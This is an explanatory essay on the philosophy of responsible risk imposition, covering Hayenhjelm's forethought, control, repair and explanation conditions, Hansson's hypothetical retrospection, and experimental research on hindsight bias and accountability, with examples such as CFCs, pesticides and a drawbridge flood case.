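# Responsible risk-taking under uncertainty: control, repair and answerability as conditions on introducing powerful new technologies

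## What it means to impose a risk responsibly

A risk imposition is an act that creates or increases a chance of harm to other people. Examples include driving through a town, selling a new drug and releasing a new chemical into the air. Philosophers have mostly asked when such acts are permissible, including how large the chance of harm may be, what benefits are needed to justify it, and whether the people at risk must have agreed. In *Responsible Risking, Forethought, and the Case of Human Gene Editing*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm accepts that some risk impositions are permissible and asks what it would take to carry one out responsibly.

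Hayenhjelm teaches philosophy at Umeå University in Sweden. Her chapter appeared in 2024 in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, a Routledge essay collection edited by Adriana Placani and Stearns Broadhead. She tries out her answer on heritable gene editing, but it applies to any deliberate act that introduces a new source of harm, raises an existing risk, or contributes to a risk less directly. It excludes only far-fetched consequences. An act can impose a risk even if no harm follows, as when a driver speeds past a school and hits nobody.

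### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen, but decision theorists use the word more narrowly. As Placani and Broadhead recount in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, the economist Frank Knight in 1921 limited "risk" to uncertainty that can be measured and called the rest "uncertainty". *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's study of a century of hazards and regulators' slow reactions to them, adds ignorance as a third condition and gives a dated example of each.

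Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how probable each one is. The agency's example is asbestos since 1965, by which time the diseases caused by the dust and their likelihood were known. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no good basis for estimating its probability. From 1969 onwards, for example, people knew that antibiotics in animal feed might lead to human resistance to the same antibiotics, but not how likely this was. Under ignorance, people don't know some of the possible outcomes. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They were nearly inert in ordinary conditions and, by the usual tests, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. *Twelve late lessons*, a later chapter of the same study, explains that people did not appreciate that an ozone hole was possible until scientists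 proposed a mechanism for ozone depletion in 1974.

A substance can move from one condition to another as people learn more about it. The European Environment Agency counts asbestos as a case of ignorance before 1959, because until then its link to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was unknown. It also matters who has the knowledge. The agency distinguishes ignorance across a whole society from ignorance inside an institution, where somebody has the relevant knowledge but it never reaches those who decide. Most of the agency's cases include some institutional ignorance, which is harder to excuse because better communication would have prevented it.

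Pure risk, where the probabilities are known, is rare. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, holds that the only clear-cut examples are textbook ones with dice or coins assumed to be fair. Treating a real decision as if its probabilities were known is a simplification, and the experts who supplied the numbers may be wrong. The simplification is especially doubtful for a new technology, because there is no long record of its use and some of the harms may not have occurred to anyone. Responsible risk-taking is a matter of acting under uncertainty in a wide sense, which includes both unknown probabilities and unforeseen outcomes.

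### The problem of paralysis

It is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with putting someone at risk. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport, although there is a 50 percent chance that it will collapse. The bridge holds. Almost no one believes that she decided correctly, yet she did if we judge the decision only by its outcome.

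Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024) gives a starker case. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeper. He loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out. Nobody is harmed, yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, the state could rightly punish him, and his enjoyment, however great, would not justify what he did. This suggests that he wronged the sleeper in particular. Maheshwari's *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (2021) argues that imposing a risk plausibly counts as a harm only where the risk itself has harmful effects, such as distress, and the sleeper suffered none.

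People seem to have a right against being exposed to risk, as well as a right against harm, because otherwise a reckless act that happened to end well would wrong nobody. But a strict right against risk would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Driving, heating a house and running a factory all put strangers at some risk. Even making toast raises a neighbour's chance of dying in a fire by something like one in billions, and nobody needs the neighbour's permission to do it.

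Smith gives two reasons why limiting the right to risks above a certain size doesn't solve the problem. First, if the threshold is one in 500,000 and the man with the revolver picks his weapon at random from a hundred thousand six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, the sleeper's chance of dying is one in 600,000. That is below the threshold, but the act still looks like an outrage. Second, someone could dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. With a threshold between those figures, the river is the better choice, even though the chance that at least one person is harmed is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, if the million risks are independent. A threshold also fits badly with how other rights work. According to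 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

The philosopher David McCarthy, as Smith reports, takes the other option. He keeps the right against all risk, however small, but denies that it is absolute. Someone who suddenly falls ill and can only survive by taking a stranger's medicine infringes the stranger's rights, but may do it anyway. Everyday risks would be permissible infringements of the same sort. The objection is that this makes rights very weak. Saving a life is a weighty reason to infringe a right, but on this view even wanting toast instead of bread would be reason enough.

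Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal the harm would be, so that the more normal the harm, the higher the risk. If the sleeper dies in the roulette case, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the neighbour dies because someone made toast, we would need an explanation involving the wiring, the gas pipes and why no one raised the alarm. The right would then protect people against harms that are among the normal outcomes of an act, whatever their probability. This distinguishes playing roulette from making toast very well, but it is less help with a new technology, because we have to know how a thing normally behaves before we can call an outcome abnormal. CFCs ordinarily destroy ozone once they reach the stratosphere, so on Smith's measure the risk was high from the start, but nobody was in a position to see it before 1974.

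Hansson recasts the difficulty as an "exemption problem", in which people have a right against exposure to risk and the task is to say what overrides it. Hayenhjelm leaves the nature of the right open. She accepts that some risk impositions must be permissible, because the alternative is paralysis, and that people should then, morally, take great care in imposing them. To find out what that care consists in, she looks at what the person who imposes the risk will later owe to others.

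### Four questions about responsibility

Hayenhjelm distinguishes several meanings of "responsible" by the question each one answers. Role responsibility is about who is in charge, blameworthiness is about who is to blame, responsibility to repair is about who will fix the harm or compensate for it, and answerability is about why someone did what they did.

An example from Placani and Broadhead shows how different kinds of responsibility can fall on different people. The night manager of a supermarket is in charge of getting new deliveries onto the shelves, and a careless clerk drops the pallets. The manager was in charge, but the clerk is more likely to be to blame. Suppose also that the owner bears the cost of the spoiled goods. Someone could ask the clerk "Why did you do it?" about dropping the pallets, or ask the manager the same question about leaving a careless clerk alone with them.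 Pointing to a person can settle who was in charge, who is to blame and who will pay, but when someone affected by an action asks the person responsible for it "Why did you do it?", only reasons can answer the question.

Lists of the kinds of responsibility usually start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1968 distinguished causal responsibility (having brought something about), capacity responsibility (being able to reason and control one's conduct), role responsibility and liability. His moral version of liability covered both deserving blame and being obliged to make amends. Hayenhjelm separates the two, with good reason, because people can owe repair for things that were not their fault. An employer, for example, can be legally liable for what an employee did.

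She keeps three of her questions for responsible risk-taking: who is in charge, who will fix it, and why did you do it. She sets aside blame and gives little explanation, but a fair one is that being in charge, repairing and answering are things a person has to do, and a person can lose the ability to do them, for instance by starting something that nobody can stop. Deserving blame isn't a task, so it doesn't depend on keeping any ability.

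Saying that a manager is responsible for the night shift describes her job, even if she does it badly, while calling her a responsible night manager also praises her for taking its demands seriously. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does and "wrong" does not. Hayenhjelm treats "responsible" as a thick moral concept: to act responsibly is to be responsible in the descriptive sense and to be good at it. On her account, we can work out what responsible risk-taking demands by looking at what it takes to be in charge, to repair and to answer, and asking whether the person taking the risk will be able to do it.

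### T1, T2 and T3

Those tasks must be done at different times. Hayenhjelm distinguishes between T1, when the decision is made; T2, while its effects unfold and complications may arise; and T3, after the outcome is known.

When someone knocks over a vase, T1 and T2 are almost the same moment, and at T3 the vase is broken and its owner wants an explanation and perhaps payment. With a long-running policy, T2 can last for decades or even centuries. For example, the Swann Committee, a British expert body, raised concerns in the 1960s that antibiotics in animal feed could lead to resistance, but according to the European Environment Agency, nobody followed them up properly until the 1990s. By then, the people who had to deal with the problem were mostly not the ones who had first allowed the practice, and they knew more about it than their predecessors had.

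A choice that looks wise at T1 may therefore look indefensible at T3, and the person who made it can't go back and change it. For Hayenhjelm, someone can act responsibly without foreseeing everything, even if their choice later turns out to have been wrong. But they have to prepare at T1, as far as they reasonably can, for what may come up at T2 and what they may owe at T3.

### Between moral certainty and precaution

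Hayenhjelm wants a standard that sits between advice for people who already know what is morally right and advice that amounts to mere precaution. It could guide people before the moral question is settled. It could also distinguish between permissible acts, since some may still be irresponsible. It could be stricter than choosing the option with the highest expected value (the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability). But it could allow more than some versions of the precautionary principle, on which suspicion of a serious danger can be enough to justify measures against it. She means it to supplement other moral notions when they don't give a full answer, and she takes seriously the worry that it might be trivial or redundant.

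Hayenhjelm draws conditions for imposing a risk responsibly from three questions. Under the control condition, one should impose only risks that one can continue to oversee and steer. Under the repair condition, which she calls "responsibility to fix", one should impose only risks whose harms one could reverse, repair, replace or compensate. Under the explanation condition, one should impose only risks for which one could give those affected an acceptable answer. Some risks would fail these conditions however carefully they were handled, because nobody could regain control once it was lost or because nothing could make up for the worst outcome. In such cases, Hayenhjelm thinks the responsible thing may well be not to impose the risk at all.

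## The forethought condition: preparing now to answer for what may happen

The control, repair and explanation conditions all apply a more general requirement, which Hayenhjelm calls the forethought condition. People who are about to impose a risk should plan and act so that they will later be able to do what they owe to others. She states the condition three times, revising the wording, and the revisions show which parts of the idea are hard to define.

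### Three versions of the condition

In the first version, someone acts responsibly only if their plans and actions are compatible with later meeting the obligations that come with being responsible. "Later" is ambiguous because these obligations change over time. Suppose a company is about to sell a new pesticide. At T1 it ought to test the product. At T2 it ought to watch for dead birds and stop selling if they turn up. At T3 it owes people an explanation and perhaps money. The first version doesn't specify which of these obligations the company must consider when it makes its decision.

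The second version focuses on T3. At T1, people should consider whether their present actions and their plans for T2 will leave them able to meet their obligations once the outcome is known. Hayenhjelm chooses T3 because people will then have to answer for earlier failures. A company that ignored the dead birds, for example, will have to explain why. She still thinks T2 matters, and later sums up the condition as requiring people to try to avoid doing what they have reason to believe will leave them unable to meet their obligations at T2 or T3. Because of the words "reason to believe", the condition does not fault someone who destroys such an ability without having had any way of knowing it.

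That still leaves open which outcomes people must prepare to answer for. The condition would be far too lenient if it covered only the outcomes they expected. Hayenhjelm points out that many of the most harmful things ever introduced, including carbon emissions, the insecticide DDT, tobacco and plastic waste, did not seem dangerous at the start. She doubts that this alone excuses the people who introduced them. A harm may have gone unforeseen because nobody looked for it, rather than because it was impossible to foresee.

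But if people had to prepare for every possible outcome, the condition would forbid almost any large change, even a beneficial one. A policy can last so long and affect people so indirectly that one can always imagine it leading to a harm that no one could repair or explain. So the third version requires people to prepare only for outcomes that are "reasonably morally and probabilistically relevant".

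Hayenhjelm admits that this is vague. She suggests filling it in by looking at what people normally expect of each other. Nobody has to keep an ambulance waiting while they dust books on a balcony, or put money aside for food poisoning before serving friends a seafood dinner. If something goes wrong, an apology, a simple repair and a lesson for next time will usually be enough.

This works for balconies and dinners because people have long experience of both. It helps much less with a new technology, because people have no settled expectations about what an inventor should have considered. It also makes the condition partly circular. One has to prepare to answer for the relevant outcomes, but an outcome is relevant if people would not accept "I didn't prepare for that" as an answer. This circularity may be harmless in the long run, since professions such as medicine and engineering have built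 up their standards of care in much this way, accident by accident. But it leaves the condition least definite when a technology is newest.

### Why it isn't enough to keep one's options open

The word "compatible" causes a different problem. Someone who sets fire to a barn can still call the fire brigade, so an arsonist would pass the test if dealing with the fire were the only obligation.

Hayenhjelm answers that the obligations have to be taken together. The arsonist can ring the fire brigade but can't justify what he did, and may not be able to make up for the damage. That deals with arson, but less clearly with carelessness. Suppose a man burns garden waste in a dry summer. He has a decent reason, could pay for a neighbour's fence and could call for help, but he hasn't connected the hose and his phone is in the house. Nothing he has done makes it impossible for him to meet his obligations,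 but he hasn't made sure that he can.

For him to fail the condition, it must require people to prepare as well as forbid them to shut off their options. Hayenhjelm reads it that way when she discusses repair, where she asks people to act in ways that add to their ability to put things right. The demand for deliberate planning, which is in all three versions, therefore contributes more to the condition than the word "compatible" does.

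### The argument for it

Hayenhjelm doesn't number the steps of her argument, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever imposes a risk is responsible for what comes of it.
2. Being responsible brings obligations to stay in charge, to repair and to answer.
3. People ought not to make themselves unable to meet their obligations.
4. So people ought to impose risks only in ways that leave them able to stay in charge, repair and answer.

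Hayenhjelm holds that we are responsible for how things develop, not just for how we imagined they would. The obvious objection to premise 1 is that some consequences are unforeseeable. It seems unfair to hold the chemists who developed CFCs responsible for ozone depletion, which nobody then knew was possible.

Much of the unfairness goes away if we leave out blame, as Hayenhjelm does. Having to answer a question does not make someone guilty. "No one could have known, and here is what we tested" is a good answer if it is true. A duty to repair harm that one couldn't have foreseen is more controversial. Budyonny (2000), in *Book Review*, discusses essays on responsibility for harm by the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who defended something close to such a duty. Honoré compared choosing how to act to placing a bet, and argued that because people take the credit when their choices turn out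 well, it is fair that they also bear the loss when they turn out badly. The comparison fits a company that has made a fortune from its invention better than a salaried researcher.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that people take on every obligation for every consequence. The conclusion doesn't need that reading, because the third version of the condition doesn't ask anyone to prepare specifically for the unforeseeable. The hard cases are those where nobody foresaw the harm but somebody could have with more time and money. Hayenhjelm observes that acting on limited knowledge can seem sensible when better knowledge is expensive, but is a very poor excuse once people have been seriously harmed.

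Premise 2 needs less defence, though the obligations can vary. A patient who joined a drug trial knowing the likely side effects has less to complain of than someone who breathed in the same drug from a leaking factory. People can also meet many obligations through others. When a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, we expect there to be a hospital to set it and an insurer to pay the hospital.

Premise 3 is plausible if it means that people shouldn't knowingly or carelessly destroy their ability to meet their obligations, and should take reasonable steps to preserve it. It would be absurd to forbid people from ever taking on a duty they might fail to meet. Borrowers might lose their jobs before repaying a loan, and parents might die while their children are small, but we don't think they act irresponsibly for that reason alone. We think a borrower acts irresponsibly by gambling the money away,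 as do parents of a small child who never consider who would look after the child if they died.

There is a good reason to accept it in that form. Many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If so, a company that released a dangerous product and then dissolved itself would escape its duties at T3, because it would no longer exist. It must have done something wrong earlier, and we can use premise 3 to explain what. There may also be less leeway here than in the loan case, because the lender agreed to the risk of not being repaid, while people exposed to a new chemical usually haven't agreed to any risk.

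### Lucas: expecting to be questioned

Hayenhjelm takes the forward-looking part of the condition from two philosophers. One is J. R. Lucas, who explains responsibility as answerability in *Responsibility* (1993). He observes that the question "Why did you do it?" affects how I act before anyone asks it. If I accept that people may rightly question me, I will think about what I could reply. I will then be less likely to act on impulse, and will look for "faceable" reasons rather than ones I would be ashamed to admit.

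Lucas has us start explaining ourselves before the decision, though we usually think of this as something that starts after the event. Hayenhjelm adds a complication Lucas doesn't raise in this passage: the people who end up asking for an explanation may not be the ones we had in mind. A planner who has prepared a good answer for customers may have nothing to say to the people who live beside the waste dump. It would be no use telling a minority that it never occurred to us they might be affected.

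Lucas also asks, "Why did you not do something about it?" Chappell (1994) explains in *Responsibility, by J.R. Lucas* that Lucas thinks we are answerable for all our voluntary actions but only for some of our failures to act. There has to be a special reason why a failure is ours, such as a relationship we stand in. Having introduced a risk seems to be such a reason. A passer-by who notices dead birds near a field may have no duty to investigate, but the company that made the pesticide does. If that is right, imposing a risk at T1 makes a person answerable for doing nothing at T2, when they might otherwise have had no duty to act.

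### Hypothetical retrospection

Unlike Lucas, who describes an attitude, Hansson offers a procedure, which he calls hypothetical retrospection. It starts from the everyday warning "Don't do that, you'll regret it", but he thinks regret is a bad guide. Someone who turns down shares in a risky company that later makes its investors rich may well regret the choice and still believe, correctly, that it was right given what they knew. So the person looking back should ask only what they ought to have done with the information they had then.

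The procedure has five steps:

1. List the options.
2. For each option, search for the ways things could go in which it would be hardest to defend having chosen it. Hansson calls the possible courses of events "branches".
3. Choose a moment in each branch from which to look back, late enough for a fair comparison. If one option pays €10,000 in a month and the other is a lottery ticket with a draw in a year's time, the right moment is a year ahead.
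4. From each of these viewpoints, judge the choice by the moral values one holds now and by what one had good reason to believe when choosing.
5. Pick an option that is morally acceptable from every viewpoint. If there isn't one, pick an option whose worst verdict is the least bad.

Let f(a, v) be the degree to which option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v, where 0 means no violation. The decision rule recommends an option for which f(a, v) = 0 for every v. If no such option exists, it recommends one whose highest value of f(a, v) across all viewpoints is as low as possible.

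This worked decision extends Hansson's example of a factory owner. The owner will use a building for one year and must decide how to protect the workers in it from fire. The owner can afford an alarm. Sprinklers would work better, but would use up the money for fixing the bad ventilation in the main factory. The scores are made up and run from 0 (fully acceptable) to 10.

| Option | Looking back after a fire | Looking back after a year without fire | Worst score |
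|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Alarm | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sprinklers | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the owner does nothing and the building burns, he has almost no defence. Even if it doesn't burn, he left people at risk when he could cheaply have protected them. If he installs the alarm and never needs it, the money was still well spent, because he had to consider the possibility of a fire in which it would have saved lives. If there is a fire with the alarm installed, everyone gets out, but some lose their belongings and a few breathe in smoke. The owner can say that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have left a hundred other people in bad air, which is a fair defence, though perhaps not a complete one. If he installs sprinklers and there is no fire, he has to explain himself to those hundred people. No option scores 0 in every case, so he chooses the alarm, whose worst score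 is 3.

The rule resembles the cautious principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but its scores measure how wrong the choice was, not how badly things turned out. Probability affects these scores. If the building were full of solvents, a fire would be likely and choosing the alarm would be much harder to defend. The alarm's score after a fire might rise to 7, and the owner should then buy the sprinklers.

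The rule fixes the owner's information and values at the moment of decision, so they are the same in every branch. It is therefore puzzling that the verdict on his choice could differ between branches. The best reply seems to be that he has to answer to different people in each branch. He has the same facts to draw on after a fire as after a quiet year, but he has to use them to answer a different complaint. This brings the procedure close to Hayenhjelm, who wants each outcome considered together with the people it would affect.

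Hansson considers a related objection, that imagining the future and looking back on the decision adds nothing to thinking directly about the options. He replies that the realism of hindsight makes moral thinking more serious and concrete, which can change the result. This is a claim about psychology, so evidence can count for or against it.

Two features of Hansson's procedure fit badly with technologies whose effects take decades to appear. He expects the search to stop at a fairly near date, because the options become harder to tell apart the further ahead we look. With CFCs and carbon emissions, the most important effects were distant ones. He also holds that uncertainty generally gives people more moral leeway. A man buying his wife a theatre ticket ought to choose the play she prefers if he knows which it is, but if he has only a vague idea, he may choose the one he prefers himself.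 That seems right for theatre tickets, but the same rule would reward a manufacturer for not finding out what its product might do. Anyone who combines Hansson's procedure with Hayenhjelm's condition has to add that avoidable ignorance gives no leeway.

### Preparing for harms one can't name

Both methods ask people to imagine what could go wrong, but nobody can imagine everything that could go wrong with a new technology. Hayenhjelm replies that people can prepare for dangers they can't list. A traveller can't know everything that might happen in a jungle, but "Why did you not pack a knife?" is still a fair reproach. A knife is useful against many dangers, including some the traveller never thought of.

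Her more practical example is a clinical trial, which is held because nobody yet knows whether the drug is safe. Before it begins, the researchers can still know whether the participants have given informed consent, whether there are doctors and equipment to treat side effects, and whether insurance will cover an injury. Each of these safeguards works for a wide range of harms, so the researchers don't have to predict which harm will occur. The same insurance pays for liver or kidney damage.

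How far we can prepare for unknown harms depends on how much they resemble known ones. Hayenhjelm asks for preparations that go beyond what is known, guided by "similar cases and relevant knowledge". This suits a clinical trial, because the researchers have the participants' names and addresses and can roughly estimate when any injuries will occur, and doctors know how to examine the people affected. Those who release a gas into the atmosphere have none of these advantages. Tracking where long-lasting chemicals end up, and having some way to phase them out, might have helped protect the ozone layer, whereas insurance could not have restored it. These preparations also don't require a list of possible harms, but they are larger than those for a trial, and no single company could have made them alone.

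In the jungle example, "I never thought of that" is a weak excuse if any experienced traveller would have thought of it. Hayenhjelm considers it as weak as telling someone in a group that was plainly at risk, "I never thought this would affect you". She says people can accept risky and novel projects, but not sloppy ones.

### Does imagining the outcome help?

The forethought condition assumes that people plan better if they imagine having to look back. Psychologists have tested several parts of that assumption.

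In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published the best-known experiments on imagining that an outcome is already certain. Earlier research had suggested that people explain an event more fully if they think of it as past. Because past events are usually also certain, Mitchell and her colleagues tested the two factors separately. People who took the event as certain gave longer explanations, with more reasons that referred to specific happenings. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself.

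That supports Hansson's procedure, because looking back from a branch means treating it as having happened. An owner who supposes that the building has burned down has to explain how, whereas one who asks "What if there were a fire?" can stop at "That's unlikely". But people who come up with more reasons don't always come up with better ones, and a detailed explanation may still be wrong.

Another danger is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original article on the classic 1975 experiments, in which students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence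 stating which outcome had occurred. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four sentences were false.

Across six such comparisons, Fischhoff checked 24 reported outcomes. In all 24, students who had read that the outcome happened gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one version, students who were given no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. The reported outcome also affected which facts students considered relevant. One set of students rated the relevance of a sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who had read that the British won gave it an average of 5.78, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11.

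In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They hardly managed to, and the average difference was still 9.2 points. This is a difficulty for Hansson's fourth step, which asks people to suppose that something has happened and then judge by what they knew beforehand.

Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a replication database entry, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, one successful and two failed. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized average effect of 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.60). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect across all comparisons of only d = 0.12.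 The other failed attempt, from 2024, also combined the experiment with a study of depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be fully independent. Hindsight bias has been found in many other settings, including among surgeons and voters, so it would be rash to reject it because of these results. But its size seems to depend a good deal on the people and the task.

Hindsight bias also has separate parts that can move in different directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes an experiment in which people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning of it than before, but misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what happened.

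People may be better at separating hindsight from foresight if they have to take both perspectives. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports that participants who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85 percent, then lowered it to 49.22 percent when asked to judge from foresight. Hansson's procedure requires something similar, and it also requires people to go through several branches. Making people work out how things could have gone differently has reduced hindsight bias more than any other method. So someone who looks back from only one imagined disaster may well come to think it likely, and looking back from the quiet year as well, and arguing the case in each, gives some protection against this.

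### What hindsight does to judgement at T3

The people who ask for an explanation at T3 will also know the outcome, and nobody will have made them consider the quiet year. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how knowing the outcome affects judgements about precautions. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could pile up under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would prevent this and cost $100,000 a year, while a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The students had to apply a rule from American negligence law: a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the damage multiplied by its probability. With these figures, the city should pay for the operator if the probability of a flood is above 10 percent a year.

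One group of 25 students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before anything had happened, and 6 of them (24 percent) wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a bakery had been flooded. They were told to judge the city by what it knew at the time, but 29 of them (57 percent) found that it should have hired an operator. In some of the recordings, the judge warned against hindsight and asked the students to think of other ways things might have gone. This made little difference, as 56 percent held the city liable with the warning and 58 percent without it.

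These were students deciding alone, and a trial may make people readier to find fault than a planning meeting does. But professionals show hindsight bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges. Judges who knew what harm had followed considered it more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than judges who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether some harm or other was foreseeable, though the researchers suspect that they understood this general question differently. If the result is real, it is encouraging for Hayenhjelm's approach, because "Were you prepared for something to go wrong?" would be a fairer question to ask at T3 than "Did you see this coming?"

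A person who thinks the forethought condition is about satisfying the actual judges at T3 will therefore take too many precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski expect the law to have this effect, because people who know that courts will judge them harshly spend more on safety than the risk warrants. The condition is better read as requiring people to prepare an answer that would satisfy someone who judges by what was known, or could reasonably have been known, at T1. Hansson builds this standard into his procedure. Hayenhjelm leaves more room for the views of those affected, and the explanation condition covers what they may reasonably reject.

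The students in the planning meeting, however, may have been the ones who misjudged the risk. Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underestimate the likelihood of things that haven't happened yet, and the evidence was consistent with either group's view. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the new bridge, and the witnesses disagreed about how often boats broke loose. If people are too relaxed about future risks, imagining the flood corrects their judgement rather than distorting it. Hindsight bias can make them even more relaxed. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who don't notice how much an event has taught them underestimate how much they still have to learn. For example, someone who thinks the dangers of DDT were obvious all along will probably expect to recognise similar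 dangers in future.

A written record from T1 is one remedy for unfair judgement at T3. Fischhoff also describes a study of people who had predicted the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Asked afterwards what they had predicted, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. A dated note of what a decision-maker knew, which dangers they considered and why they went ahead protects them against other people's hindsight and their own.

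### Luck

Hindsight bias is an error about how predictable the outcome was. People also tend to assume that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless, which *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls outcome bias. Behind this tendency is a problem that philosophers call moral luck, which would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Two drivers speed past a school in exactly the same way, and a child steps out in front of one of them. Most people judge that driver far more severely, although the only difference between the two drivers was beyond their control.

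The forethought condition handles the drivers quite well, because it separates what they owe from how they acted. The driver who hit the child had worse luck and so owes far more at T3: help, compensation, and an answer to the parents. But both drivers failed the condition equally at T1, since neither was driving in a way they could have defended if a child had stepped out. The same distinction applies to a careful researcher whose trial ends in a death that no one could have predicted. She may have to compensate the family, but she still acted responsibly.

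In practice, luck helps decide who has to answer. Nobody demands an explanation from the driver who got home safely, or from a company whose untested product turned out to be harmless. An unlucky person may have to answer to judges who see only the outcome. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) gives the example of the earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009. Three years later, a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The paper argues that hindsight influenced the verdict. Hindsight may not fully explain it, because the prosecutors objected to the group's reassurances as well as its failure to predict the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014.

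### Does expecting to be questioned help?

Lucas's claim that people think harder if they expect questions can also be tested. In a typical experiment, some participants learn that they will have to justify their judgement to another person, while others answer in private. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed a large number of these studies in 1999 and found that accountability does not reliably improve thinking. It leads to more careful and self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they have made up their minds. People who have already committed themselves mostly look for ways to defend what they did. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how people reached their decision than about the result. People should not know what the audience wants to hear, because they tend to move towards that view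 when they do.

On timing, this strongly supports the forethought condition. A company that first thinks about its answer after the launch will produce a defence, which it may sincerely believe. Even T1 may be too late if it is the meeting at which the board approves a product after five years of development. The people at risk from a new technology make a fairly good imagined audience because nobody can be sure in advance who they will be or what they will say, but a poor one because they will have seen how things turned out and will want to ask about that.

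## The control condition: staying able to steer and stop

Hayenhjelm's control condition requires people who impose a risk to stay able to oversee and steer it. They should still be able to decide afresh and change direction if new facts or complications come up later, at T2.

A scientist who edits genes while drunk fails the condition because she is unfit to do her job. So does one who resigns without arranging for anyone to take over. Handing a task to someone else is fine, as long as that person actually takes it on. The condition also rules out starting a process that could quickly grow beyond anyone's control, and even a sober, conscientious scientist can fail just as badly in this way. Hayenhjelm mentions worries of this sort about altering the genes of malaria-carrying mosquitoes to spread infertility among them, which could affect the ecosystem unpredictably.

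Hayenhjelm's control condition depends on whether people could oversee and rein in what they bring about, whatever they intended. She observes that this runs counter to the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose.

Read literally, the condition would forbid too much, because people lose control over most acts as soon as they have done them. A nurse can't take a vaccine back out of a patient's arm, but the health service can stop giving it to the next patient, so it controls the programme even though it can't undo any single injection. That control lasts only while there are patients left to vaccinate. If the service vaccinated everyone on the first day, it could only repair any harm.

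We also can't expect people to prevent every bad outcome. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, give the example of the director of a public transport company, who is responsible for passengers' safety. We expect the director to make sure the company hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. If a freak storm or a terrorist attack still kills passengers, the director may have done everything the role demanded. Their standard is the ability to secure the result under normal circumstances, and this is also a sensible reading of the control condition. The standard is harder to apply to a new technology, because nobody yet knows what its normal circumstances are.

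### What control consists of

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom van de Poel and Sand quote, says that to "see to it" that something happens, we have to satisfy ourselves that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change it if it isn't. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similarly holds that controlling a risk takes both knowledge and the technical, administrative, legal or political capacity to act on it. If we add Hayenhjelm's point about successors, there are four things to check before a launch.

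The first question is whether anyone will know what is happening. A pesticide company, for example, needs someone to count dead birds, a count from before the launch for comparison, and a way for bad news to reach the people who make decisions.

Then someone has to be able to change course quickly enough. If a harm doubles every week and people need six weeks to notice it and respond, it will be 64 times as large by the time they do. A slow response may be good enough for a harm that grows by a few percent a year.

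Someone must also have the authority to act. An engineer may see a fault and know how to fix it, but need permission from a board that doesn't want to lose sales. A regulator may have the evidence but no legal power to order a recall, or the power but too little political support to use it.

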